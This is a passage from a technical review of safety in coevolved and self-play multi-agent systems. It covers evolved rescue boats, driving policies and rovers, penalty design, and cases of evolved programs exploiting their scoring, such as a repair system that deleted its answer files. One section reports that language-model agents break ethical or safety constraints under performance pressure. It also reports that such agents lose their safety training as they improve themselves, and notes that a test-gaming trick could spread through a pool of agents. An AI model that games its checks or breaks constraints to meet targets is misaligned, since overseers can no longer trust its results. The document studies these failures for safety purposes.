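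Their argument could apply to collision avoidance. Suppose a boat that passes close to its teammates makes 18 rescues when the teammate holds a steady course, but only 10 when the teammate swerves, because the boats often collide and are disabled. A boat that keeps its distance makes 16 rescues either way, so it averages more rescues as long as fewer than three-quarters of its partners hold steady. Early in training, when most networks steer erratically, selection would favour a cautious boat that copes with almost any partner, and such a boat might well keep clear of unfamiliar partners too.

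But the advantage depends on the partners remaining unpredictable. Once more than three-quarters of them hold steady, close passing scores higher, and the caution starts to disappear. Judging each network by its best result with several partners weakens the caution further. When half of the partners swerve and each network is tried with five, the close passer's best result averages almost 18 rescues. A designer who scores networks this way to find better teams may therefore remove the robustness that Wiegand and Potter describe.

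Their argument also concerns how robust the score is. In a simulator where boats pass through each other, a policy can score just as well with new teammates while colliding with every one of them.

### Private conventions

Two boats meeting head-on pass safely if both turn to starboard or both turn to port. If one turns to starboard and the other to port, they move to the same side and may collide. The COLREGs require both boats to turn to starboard if they are power-driven. A coevolved team doesn't have that rule unless the designer supplies it. Once most potential partners turn to port, turning to port is safer, so selection spreads it. If neither side has an initial advantage, about half of training runs should settle on port.

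A team that turns to port could pass any number of tests among its own members without a collision, but it would turn towards a vessel that follows the COLREGs by turning to starboard. A penalty for collisions does not remove this problem, because both conventions avoid collisions equally well during training. The team lacks practice with vessels that use the other convention.

Separate populations allow narrower conventions that work only between particular teammates. Boat 3 might evolve to give way to everyone while boat 5 evolves to hold its course. The pair works well, but if an operator later puts two boats with boat 5's policy in the same team, neither will give way to the other. A spare boat can therefore cause trouble even if it comes from the same fleet.

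Researchers have used driving simulators to measure what happens when partners change. They mostly use self-play, in which one policy controls every car in a scene and learns by reinforcement learning. Self-play has no separate populations but, as in coevolution, the agents practise mainly with partners from their own training process. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may be unable to coordinate safely with humans.

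### Self-play drivers among human traffic

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars on 200 short traffic scenes recorded on real roads. A car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and no other reward. The simulator removed any car that hit another or left the road, so a car that crashed could not earn the reward. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of incidental compliance.

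When the self-play policy drove every car, 4.0 per cent of the cars collided. When one of these cars drove among replays of recorded human drivers in the same scenes, its collision rate rose to 24.2 per cent. Collisions were most common where paths crossed. A self-play car that had to cross the path of one or more vehicles had a collision rate of between 40 and 65 per cent, although about 73 per cent of the recorded vehicles crossed no other vehicle's path.

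Replayed cars follow their recorded tracks whatever happens around them, so even a good driver would hit some of them. Policies trained among the replayed cars from the start, with the same reward, help to separate that effect from unfamiliarity. They collided in 12.6 per cent of cases on the training scenes, so a policy with practice in that traffic could avoid about half of the self-play cars' collisions. On new scenes the difference was smaller, with collision rates of 19.5 per cent for these policies and 27.3 per cent for the self-play cars.

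In a larger experiment, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*) did penalise collisions, deducting 1 point for each, the same amount that agents earned for reaching their destination. Agents trained by ordinary self-play had a collision rate of 1.0 per cent among copies of themselves and 2.7 per cent among replayed humans.

| Study and training | Scenes | Collision penalty | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans |
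|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky, self-play | Training | No | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky, self-play | New | No | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky, self-play with human data | New | No | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, self-play | New | Yes | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, self-play with 30 minutes of human data | New | Yes | 0.2% | 2.0% |

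The lower rates in the second study cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, because that study also used a different simulator, many more scenes and over 140 times as much simulated driving, and it tested the car that had made the recordings rather than a random one. Collisions were still more than twice as common among strangers as among copies.

The self-play cars in the second study had also developed their own driving style. They drove fast and through narrow gaps, finishing their trips in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for cars that also learned from human data. Of the collisions that the plain self-play cars caused, 23.3 per cent changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the range where serious injury becomes much more likely. The share was 2.0 per cent for the cars that also learned from human data.

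Both studies trained a network to imitate recorded drivers, then penalised the self-play policy for departing from what that network would do. In the second study, 30 minutes of recordings cut the rate of collisions that the car itself caused from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the cars trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases. *TerraZero* (2026), a study of self-play in generated traffic, argues that anchoring a policy to recorded behaviour in this way limits what it can discover. That limit might be welcome in a harbour, where vessels already follow a common set of rules.

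Policies can also collide more often with copies of themselves if they never trained with them. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among replayed human drivers. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases among the replayed drivers, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent among copies of themselves.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a driving policy trained by self-play, with a penalty for collisions, in several kinds of traffic. In the most interactive scenes, it scored 59.5 out of 100 among other self-play drivers, 46.7 among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, and 38.8 among replayed recordings of human drivers. These figures are not collision rates. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination, and otherwise its score depends on comfort and lane-keeping.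 The researchers conclude that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained with.

The self-play driver's 35 per cent drop among replayed humans is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because two rule-based planners, which had not trained with any partners, also scored about 30 and 40 per cent lower there than among the self-play cars. Traffic that never reacts seems to be harder for almost every driver. In these scenes the self-play driver outscored both rule-based planners in every kind of traffic, though its score was still low.

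### Training with many different partners

A designer who knows that partners will change can vary them during training. If half the vessels it meets turn to port and half to starboard, a boat that always turns the same way risks a collision in half its head-on meetings. A boat that watches the other vessel and responds does better, which creates selection pressure for that behaviour.

In *Fitness Shaping For Multiple Teams*, Cook and Tumer (2022) applied this idea to coevolution. They evolved a pool of nine rovers that had to work in teams of six, which allows 84 different teams. They added up each rover's difference fitness across many teams, so a rover scored well only if it contributed to most of the teams it joined. When they instead drew one random team per mission and used ordinary G or D, the rovers failed to learn useful policies.

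Rovers trained in 42 of the 84 teams performed almost as well across all 84 as rovers trained in every team, and those trained in 21 reached 90 per cent of that performance. With only 10 training teams, performance fell sharply. Cook and Tumer suggest that each rover needs only about three behaviours, one for each of the most valuable points, and that training in 21 teams was nearly enough to learn them. A task with more distinct roles would probably require training in more teams.

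This result is encouraging for an operator who swaps boats within a fleet. It is weaker evidence about encounters with a ferry, or with a vessel that disrupts the team on purpose, like the one in Gonzalez and colleagues' river trials. All nine rovers evolved together, so they could share a convention that no outsider knows. The score also contained no safety term, and the study did not count collisions.

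Driving researchers have gone further by varying what the partners are rewarded for. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025). According to Cornelisse and colleagues, it used nine individually tuned reward terms and several ways of randomising the simulated world. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites GIGAFLOW's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, in traffic where every vehicle used its policy. GIGAFLOW also did very well on the CARLA driving benchmarks, where the other vehicles do not use its policy, and rarely hit them.

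Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They gave each simulated driver its own random weight for the collision penalty, so some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else while others largely ignored them. Practice in this mixed traffic seems to have helped, since their better model collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW on the CARLA benchmarks. But they did not test the same model without the mixture, so it is uncertain how much the varied partners contributed.

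The cars did much worse on rules that the reward left out. The researchers deliberately gave no penalty for driving through stop lines, because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way". On the benchmarks, where the signs mean "stop", the cars usually stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations the researchers watched, there was nobody the car needed to give way to. In another 24 per cent, the car gave way but stopped before or after the line. In the remaining 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

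## Collisions and other unintended actions on record

The Tartu researchers knew they had left stop lines out of the reward. More often, designers leave an action out because they don't foresee that an agent might take it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected such cases by asking researchers for first-hand accounts of evolved programs, simulated creatures and robots that had surprised them. They received 90 accounts and published 32.

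Most of the 32 cases involve single creatures or programs, and none involves cooperative coevolution. They are still relevant because in most of them selection works as it does for the rescue boats.

### Shortcuts that raised the score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, scoring each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or move like snakes, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

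Closing one loophole can leave another. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them on how high their centre of gravity got. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures became a long pole with a heavy head, and toppled head first so that the foot swung up. They scored almost ten times higher without jumping, and Krcah found this out only by watching them.

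The most destructive case involves GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one set of experiments, a candidate's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. The score did not account for what a program did to the rest of the computer. Once all the scores were equal, their covariance with every trait was zero, so selection no longer favored working programs over broken ones.

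GenProg also produced programs that obeyed a limit without doing the job. When researchers capped processor time, some programs slept forever and so used none. A fleet that stays moored also has no collisions, so a violation count means little without the mission score.

With several robots, the results also depend on which robots earn the points. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens to a wall. Pushing a large token took at least two robots and earned every member of the group one point. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it and nothing for the others. When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate in all 20 runs. When it held both sizes, groups of unrelated robots always specialised in small tokens, even though a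 large token earned the group ten points in total.

Competition can also produce deception. Lehman and colleagues describe robots that could switch on a blue light and earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. In some runs, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and their competitors then evolved to light up beside the poison. In other runs, robots lit up at the food but parked behind it, where other robots could not see the light.

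A shared team fitness removes the reason to mislead a teammate but does not protect anyone outside the team. If swerving towards a ferry made it give way, G would include the extra rescues but not the ferry's lost time.

### Flaws in the simulator

If a simulator lets boats pass through each other, it rewards routes that would end in a wreck on a real river. Lehman and colleagues report several cases in which a flaw in the simulated physics had a similar effect.

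| What the score rewarded | Flaw in the simulator | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Low energy in an arrangement of carbon atoms | Atoms could share a position | All the atoms sat at a single point |
| Jumping, in simulated creatures | Some contacts between a creature's own body parts caused an error | Creatures knocked their own parts together and shot into the air |
| Movement over the ground, in soft robots | Robots with few cells ran on longer time steps | Small robots sank into the ground between steps, and the correction pushed them along |
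| Gentle braking of an aircraft on a carrier | Very large forces overflowed and could count as zero | Controllers applied enormous force and got perfect scores |

The carbon model is the closest case to a simulator that doesn't model collisions, because it let atoms overlap. The physicists who had supplied the model corrected this. The next results again had very low energy but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

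The aircraft case matters most to a designer who plans to add a safety term to a fitness function that lacks one. Robert Feldt's fitness function already had such a term, which measured the mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. But the simulator sometimes computed a force of zero for the most violent braking. Feldt grew suspicious because almost perfect solutions appeared at once, when he had expected the problem to take many generations. He might easily have missed a flaw that raised the scores by only a few per cent.

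A similar flaw could benefit fast boats. Suppose two boats, each 60 centimetres long and travelling at 1.7 metres per second, meet head-on in a simulator that checks for overlap once a second. They move 3.4 metres relative to each other between checks, so they would pass through each other undetected about two times in three. Slower boats overlap for longer, so the simulator would record more of their collisions, and a collision penalty would fall most heavily on them.

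### Careful conduct that the score did not ask for

Some unscored conduct on record is careful. One well-known experiment looks like a case in which a robot evolved to avoid walls without any reward for doing so, but its fitness function shows otherwise. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, evolved the controller of a real robot, 55 millimetres across, in an arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. At each step the robot earned

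Φ = V(1 − i)

where V is the average speed of its wheels and i is the activation of its most active proximity sensor. Both lie between 0 and 1. The closer the robot came to a wall, the higher i rose and the less the robot earned, so the score rewarded avoidance directly.

The score had no term for recharging. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and it could recharge on a black patch in one corner, where it earned nothing. But a robot with a flat battery also earned nothing, and one that recharged could keep going for up to 150 steps. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot returned to the patch repeatedly. If a designer counts "never run out of power" as a constraint, this is incidental compliance.

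The robot came back with about 10 per cent of its charge left, less than two seconds before it would have stopped, and set off again as soon as it could turn round. Selection on the score should produce this behaviour, because returning early loses time and unused charge adds nothing to the score. A safety margin that isn't scored therefore tends to shrink to whatever the mission needs, whereas a harbour operator would want its boats to turn back with more charge in reserve.

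The habit also depended on the robot's surroundings. The robot navigated by a lamp above the charger, and when the researchers switched the lamp off, it ended up circling in the middle of the arena. In another experiment, they added obstacles after the robot had learned to find the charger, and let evolution continue. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions.

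Two other habits evolved in an experiment in a looping maze, where the score rewarded speed, straight motion and distance from obstacles. The robot had six proximity sensors on one side and two on the other. The score did not favour either direction of travel, but robots that drove with the two-sensor side in front tended to get stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population. The best robots also drove at only about half the maximum speed, according to Floreano and Keller, despite the reward for speed. When researchers raised the robot's speed artificially, it collided often, because its sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and it detected walls too late. Selection can therefore produce cautious driving that no designer specified, provided that reckless driving lowers the score quickly enough.

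Floreano and Keller describe an experiment that evolved predator and prey robots against each other. A predator's fitness depended only on how quickly it touched the prey. In one of the simulated runs, the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. They almost always caught the prey before they would have reached a wall, so a predator that could not avoid walls scored about as well as one that could.

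This was competitive coevolution, and Floreano and Keller do not report how many wall collisions occurred. But the mechanism requires only that skilled agents rarely meet a hazard. Rescue boats that become very efficient in training missions with little traffic might seldom come near another vessel, and so could lose the ability to avoid one.

Behaviour that helps others but burdens the organism sometimes persists because of how the genes encode it. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that could release a molecule which helped their neighbours. The researchers kept the burden of making the molecule small until the organisms had evolved to release it, and then increased it. Most populations quickly stopped releasing the molecule, but some continued, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. In these populations, the genes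 for releasing the molecule often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped the release was likely to do other damage.

Something similar could happen in a boat's network, because the same weights control everything the boat does. A mutation that makes a boat pass closer to traffic may also spoil its search for swimmers, and so be selected against. A designer would be unwise to count on this, because most of the populations stopped helping their neighbours once helping put them at a large disadvantage.

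### An evolved swarm on open water

Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, tested controllers evolved in simulation on up to ten small boats in Lisbon. The boats operated in a semi-enclosed stretch of water connected to the Tagus, in winds of up to 40 kilometres per hour, and each boat broadcast its position to its neighbours every second. All the boats in a test ran the same network, so the method evolved a single shared controller, without a separate population for each boat.

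The fitness was not silent about closeness. In every task, Duarte and colleagues multiplied the task score by a safety coefficient:

S = 0.1 + 0.9 × min(d, 3) / 3

Here d is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial. A team kept its full score if its boats always stayed at least three metres apart, and a tenth of it if two boats touched.

In one task, eight boats had to travel together to a series of waypoints. All three controllers tested on the water did this without collisions, although the boats drifted twice as fast as in the simulator. This is encouraging for evolved control, but each controller ran for only four minutes, for a total of twelve. The tests also do not show how the boats would have behaved without the safety coefficient, because every task included it.

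In another task, the boats had to keep visiting all parts of an area of 10,000 square metres. Their fitness rewarded covering the area but included no penalty for leaving it. Eight boats ran for five minutes in each of three areas of different shapes. Some crossed the boundary, then quickly returned and carried on. Water outside the boundary earned no points, so boats could score more by returning.

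Duarte and colleagues attribute the crossings to wind, currents, GPS errors and crowding, and do not count them. The fitness function may partly cause the crowding. A boat with others close by could protect the safety coefficient by moving over the line, losing only a little coverage. Brief crossings do no harm in a temperature survey, which was one of the jobs the researchers had in mind, but they would be violations if the boundary marked the edge of a shipping lane.

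### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning has produced similar behaviour in teams. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. After the hiders had some time to prepare, they received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward specifically for using the boxes or ramps.

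In the hide-and-seek game, an agent that left the play area by going too far outside an 18-metre square received −10, ten times the most it could gain or lose by hiding or seeking in a single step. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that without such a penalty, the researchers saw hiders in rare cases learn to take a box and run away with it endlessly. A hider far from the arena is hard to see, and the basic reward did not require it to stay.

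The penalty applied only to agents, not equipment. Packt Hub also reports that hiders exploited the simulated contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area, so the seekers had nothing to climb. A rule that keeps every boat inside the operating area would have a similar gap if a boat could push a buoy or a drifting dinghy out of it.

The most famous behaviour took much longer to appear. After about 110 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders had learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the area. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. By about 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" on it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an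 agent could move a box while standing on it and gripping it.

Box surfing harmed nobody, but its late appearance matters for safety testing. A tester who approved the seekers after 110 million games would have had no reason to expect it, and only the opponents changed over the next 270 million games. A clean test record therefore applies only to the policies tested, not to later versions of them.

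Such changes are hard to notice from the score. Baker and colleagues warn that when teams compete, the reward may not make clear whether both sides are improving or have stalled. They tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked, but they say good measures of this kind get harder to design as environments grow. In a post about the work, OpenAI says that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways, but gives no rate.

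### Language-model agents

A rescue boat's network begins with random weights, but developers have usually trained a large language model to refuse harmful requests before anyone gives it a target to meet. Studies of agents built on language models therefore show how pressure for results can affect existing safe behavior.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 leading models of the time in 40 scenarios modelled on real workplaces. Each scenario involved a performance target and an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version the agent was directly ordered to achieve the outcome, and in the other it was only under pressure to meet the target. Violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent, with most models at or above 25 per cent.

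These are actual rates, which the evolutionary cases lack, but they describe how finished models respond to pressure within a task, not what happens when an algorithm selects agents for results over many generations. All the models faced the same scenarios, so differences in how their developers built or trained them must account for much of the wide range in rates. An evolved boat has no such earlier training unless its designer supplies it.

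Agents can also become less safe as they improve themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that learn from their own experience, for example by storing memories of past tasks or writing tools for later use. They found that the model's safety training became less effective as memories accumulated, and that agents introduced security weaknesses when they made and reused tools. This affected even agents built on the strongest models they tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pattern resembles a coevolved team that starts with a safe hand-written policy and loses it while being selected only for rescues, although the two kinds of agents change through different processes.

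*EvoChamber* is closer to coevolution. In this system, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoChamber*, keep a pool of agents that all run on the same language model and differ in their memories, instructions and past results. For each task, the system picks a team of three. The team receives one reward between 0 and 1, and the stated objective is to maximise the sum of these rewards over a long series of tasks. The reward updates a running estimate of each member's competence at that type of task:

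new competence = (1 − α) × old competence + α × reward

The constant α sets how much the latest task counts. The system uses these estimates to choose later teams. At regular intervals, it copies agents that dominate one type of task, merges near-duplicates and removes agents whose recent scores lag. The model's weights never change.

The objective has no term for safety. The three sets of tasks measure accuracy in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. On the mathematics tasks, the system reached 63.9 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent for the best earlier method. These results do not show whether the agents became more or less careful during training.

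A bad habit could spread faster in *EvoChamber* than in ordinary coevolution. When a team fails or its members disagree, the members work out what the successful approach did differently, and the system writes the lesson into the memory of every agent whose competence at that type of task is below the pool's median. A trick that one agent used to satisfy a faulty test, like GenProg's empty or missing outputs, might therefore reach a large part of the pool after a single task, whereas in the standard loop a candidate for boat 3 cannot pass anything to the candidates for boat 5. This possibility follows from the design, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

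### Why the cases do not give a rate

In none of these cases did anyone count safety violations by a cooperatively coevolved team whose fitness function omitted safety. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of safety methods, such as Gonzalez and colleagues' boat simulations with the prescribed rules switched off and measurements of collision costs in unconstrained rover teams.

The anecdotes show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often they operate. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 accounts as a "greatest hits" collection, which makes trouble look more common than it is, and nobody knows how many other experiments ran without incident. Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report the final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, so a team that misbehaved until someone corrected its fitness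 function may never be reported. We can't tell from the published record which bias is larger.

The collection also depends on what surprised researchers. A creature that somersaults when it should jump is memorable, but a boat that passes another at five metres instead of 13 looks ordinary on a screen. Researchers may therefore be least likely to record the violations that matter most in a harbour.

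To measure how often this training produces safety violations, researchers would have to train many teams on the same fitness function, without safety constraints, and log the violations in each generation. They would also need a comparison group in which the algorithm picks survivors at random, to separate the effect of selection from drift. The number of training runs would matter more than the number of test missions, because every mission by one trained team uses the same policies. Duarte and colleagues evolved controllers ten times for each task, but ten runs would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If three of ten teams learned to cut across traffic, the true proportion could plausibly lie anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent.

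## Putting safety into the fitness: penalties and who is charged for them

A designer who doesn't want to rely on teams happening to comply can subtract points from the fitness for each safety violation. Colby, Knudson and Tumer (2014), in *Multiagent Flight Control in Dynamic Environments with Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, did this with teams of simulated aircraft and found no violations in any team that training had settled on. Because the fitness penalized violations, this is evidence about penalties, not about training on mission success alone.

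### The 2014 flight study

The aircraft had to observe points of interest laid out in a grid, as a team might when it monitors a forest fire that keeps changing. Each point counted once. Two aircraft that came within one unit of distance of each other committed a separation violation. The team's score was

G = points observed − β × separation violations

where β is the penalty for one violation. Each aircraft's network took in eight numbers, which summarised where the other aircraft and the active points were in four quadrants around it, and its output set the aircraft's movement. Training followed the standard loop, with difference fitness D computed from this G. Because G counted violations, D did too.

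To keep violations out of the finished teams, Colby and colleagues set β, the penalty for each violation, higher than the total value of all the points, so a single violation took off more than a perfect mission was worth. They also made mutations larger whenever the search began to converge on a solution with violations, which pushed it towards other solutions.

Three experiments were run 125 times each. In the first, every point was active throughout the mission. In the other two, each point was active for only a quarter of the mission, so the aircraft had to keep changing their routes.

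| Aircraft | Points | Points active | Average coverage | Range of coverage | Violations in converged teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | Throughout | 90% | 84–100% | None |
| 5 | 100 | A quarter of the mission | 92% | 88–100% | None |
| 100 | 225 | A quarter of the mission | 92% | 87–100% | None |

A conventional search algorithm that planned the aircraft's moves jointly served as a comparison. With 25 fixed points, it covered everything without a violation, slightly better than evolution. With 100 changing points, it had time to plan only five steps ahead and covered 82 per cent. With 100 aircraft, there were too many combinations of moves for it to work.

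These are good results for a method that rewards safety directly. But Colby and colleagues report no run with β set to zero, where the score would have counted only points, so the study doesn't show how much of the separation came from the penalty. The mission itself may have helped to keep the aircraft apart. Colby and colleagues note that in the crowded experiment, spreading out to avoid violations also gave fairly good coverage. But they blame the penalty for much of the coverage that the teams missed, which suggests that the two aims conflicted to some extent.

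The mutation rule also affects how to interpret the zero violation counts. The algorithm kept disturbing any population that was settling on a solution with violations, so having no violations was partly a condition for converging. Colby and colleagues don't say how many new missions the finished teams flew, and 125 runs without violations do not by themselves establish a violation rate of zero.

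### What a large penalty does not secure

Within a single mission, if β is greater than the total value of the points, a team with fewer violations always scores higher, and points matter only between teams with equally many violations. This no longer holds when the algorithm averages fitness over several missions, as Gonzalez and colleagues did with their boats.

Suppose a perfect mission is worth 100 points and the penalty β for each violation is 101. Policy A scores 90 points and never commits a violation. Policy B scores 92 points before penalties but commits one violation in 1 per cent of its missions. The penalty lowers B's average score by 1.01 points to 90.99, so selection favours B. B would win at any violation rate below about 2 per cent.

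A larger β helps only if B commits a violation in the missions sampled. If the algorithm averages over 20 missions, one violation takes about five points off the average, and β would have to exceed 2,000 for any violation in the sample to outweigh a perfect score. But 82 per cent of the time, B's 20 missions will contain no violation. Selection tests B again in every generation, though, and over ten generations B has an 87 per cent chance of at least one violation, so a large enough penalty will probably remove it eventually. Whether the population contains something like B when training stops then depends on how often mutation produces such policies.

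Very large penalties can also stall training at the start, when aircraft with random networks steer into each other. With β at 101, a team that hardly moves, observes five points and commits no violations scores 5, while a team that observes 60 points and commits one violation scores −41. Selection keeps the first team, although the second is much closer to being useful. D eases this problem in large teams. Among 100 aircraft with random networks, at least one will almost certainly commit a violation. Plain G would then lower the fitness of all 100, whereas D lowers it only for the aircraft that were too close.

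The penalty also gives a team no reason to keep a margin beyond the limit. Two aircraft that pass 1.01 units apart lose no fitness, so if closer passes save time, selection will tend to reduce any wider margin, as it did with the battery reserve of Floreano and Mondada's robot. A gust of wind that the simulator leaves out could then cause a violation. A designer can allow for this by setting the penalty distance above the required separation, at some loss of coverage.

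Conduct that the penalty doesn't cover stays unscored. If a harbour adds a penalty for collisions to G, G still doesn't score right-of-way violations. Boats trained to avoid collisions might even break the right-of-way rules more often, if the quickest way to stay clear of a ferry is to turn the wrong way.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive the smallest penalty that makes the best policy a safe one, whatever the other rewards are. Their model has a single agent that moves step by step until it reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and both end the mission. When the penalty needs to be larger than the ordinary rewards at all, its size is

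penalty = (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) × T / C

Here T is the longest expected mission length under any policy that eventually ends the mission. C is the environment's controllability, which measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of a safe ending. C is 1 if the environment is fully predictable and falls towards 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

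When C is 1, the formula gives the most a policy could gain over a whole mission, which is close to the rule Colby and colleagues used. But policies A and B differ by only 0.01 in their chance of finishing safely, and if C is 0.01, the penalty has to be a hundred times larger, or 10,000 for a mission worth 100. B's violations then take an average of 100 points off its score, as much as a perfect mission is worth. For a policy that commits a violation once in a thousand missions, the penalty would have to be 100,000. Under any fixed penalty, therefore, some violation rate is low enough to be worth accepting for a few extra points.

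In this result, a safe policy is one that minimizes the chance of reaching an unsafe state. On a crowded river with a strong current, that minimum might still be too high for the harbour. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which evolution may not find. In a coevolved team, C would change as the teammates changed, so a penalty that was large enough early in training might be too small later.

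Calculating C exactly would require knowing how every possible policy turns out. The practical algorithm in *ROSARL* tracks the highest and lowest returns the agent has come to expect and uses the gap between them as the penalty. This assumes in effect that C is 1, though the estimated penalty tends to grow when the agent keeps entering unsafe states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the choice of penalty in a small grid with a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's own a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed training.

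A delay between an unsafe action and the resulting violation can also raise the required penalty, because the agent may still collect reward in the meantime. For example, a boat going too fast to stop may pick up a swimmer before it hits the quay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls an action unsafe if it leads to an unsafe state within a certain number of steps. It then calculates how large the penalty must be, given this extra reward, for every safe action to be worth more than every unsafe one. The calculation assumes that each action has one definite result, so it leaves out the rare accidents that make B hard to remove.

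### Who pays under difference fitness

Suppose only boats A and B collide. G falls by β. The collision would not have happened without A, so A's D also falls by β, and B's D falls by β for the same reason. Together they lose 2β for a single collision, which is appropriate because D is meant to measure what each boat could have changed, and either boat could have prevented the collision. Selection then favours avoidance in both populations.

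However, D does not depend on who was at fault. If A cut across B's path when B had the right of way, both boats still lose the same amount. B's population is therefore under pressure to swerve, even though the COLREGs generally require the vessel with right of way to hold its course so that the other can predict its movements. Some defensive steering might be welcome in a harbour, but a ferry captain may find it harder to predict a team in which every boat swerves.

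A boat can cause a collision without being in it, as when boat C forces A into B's path. Rerunning the whole mission without C would avoid the collision, so C would be penalized β. Gonzalez and colleagues take a shortcut and only delete C from the record of the mission. A and B still collide in that record, so C is not penalized.

Limits that involve more than two vehicles can produce stranger results. Suppose a harbour allows at most three boats in a swimming zone at once, and G drops by a fixed penalty P if there are more.

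| Boats in the zone | Penalty in G | Penalty with one of them removed | Amount each boat in the zone loses under D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | P | 0 | P |
| 5 | P | P | 0 |
| 6 | P | P | 0 |

With four boats in the zone, each receives the full penalty, because removing any one would bring the number down to the permitted three. With five, removing one still leaves too many, so none is penalized. A fifth boat that follows the other four into the zone therefore avoids a penalty, keeps the credit for any rescues it adds, and removes the other four's penalties. If there are swimmers to reach, selection does not favor emptying an overcrowded zone one boat at a time.

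Going back to plain G doesn't solve this, because the penalty is fixed. Each of the five boats would lose P, but so would any candidate that replaced it in the same team and stayed outside the zone, since four boats would still be inside. If G instead loses P for each boat above the limit, removing one of five boats reduces the total penalty from 2P to P, and each boat in the zone loses P however crowded it gets.

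The choice of stand-in for a missing vehicle can matter for a different reason. Colby and Tumer tested D on a task in which agents had to spread out, scored by the average distance to the nearest neighbour. Removing any agent left more room and raised the score, so a score based on simple removal would have given the agents only small variations to learn from. They therefore replaced the missing agent with a default one at a fixed distance. Collision penalties pose a similar problem because an absent boat can never hit anything. Comparing each boat with a cautious default boat could measure more fairly how much risk its steering adds, but it would not correct the fixed penalty in the zone.

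### Blame for joint side effects

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies harm that arises only when several robots act together. For example, warehouse robots carrying large shelves down a corridor block human workers when several do it at once, but not when one does it alone. Each robot first plans how best to do its own job. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for their combined behavior and divides it among them, and the robots plan again with their shares taken into account.

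To divide the penalty, the method asks how much each robot could have reduced it by changing only the relevant things under its control, such as the size of the shelf it carries. If robot i could have reduced the joint penalty by r_i, its weight is, apart from a tiny constant,

b_i = ½ × (R* + r_i)

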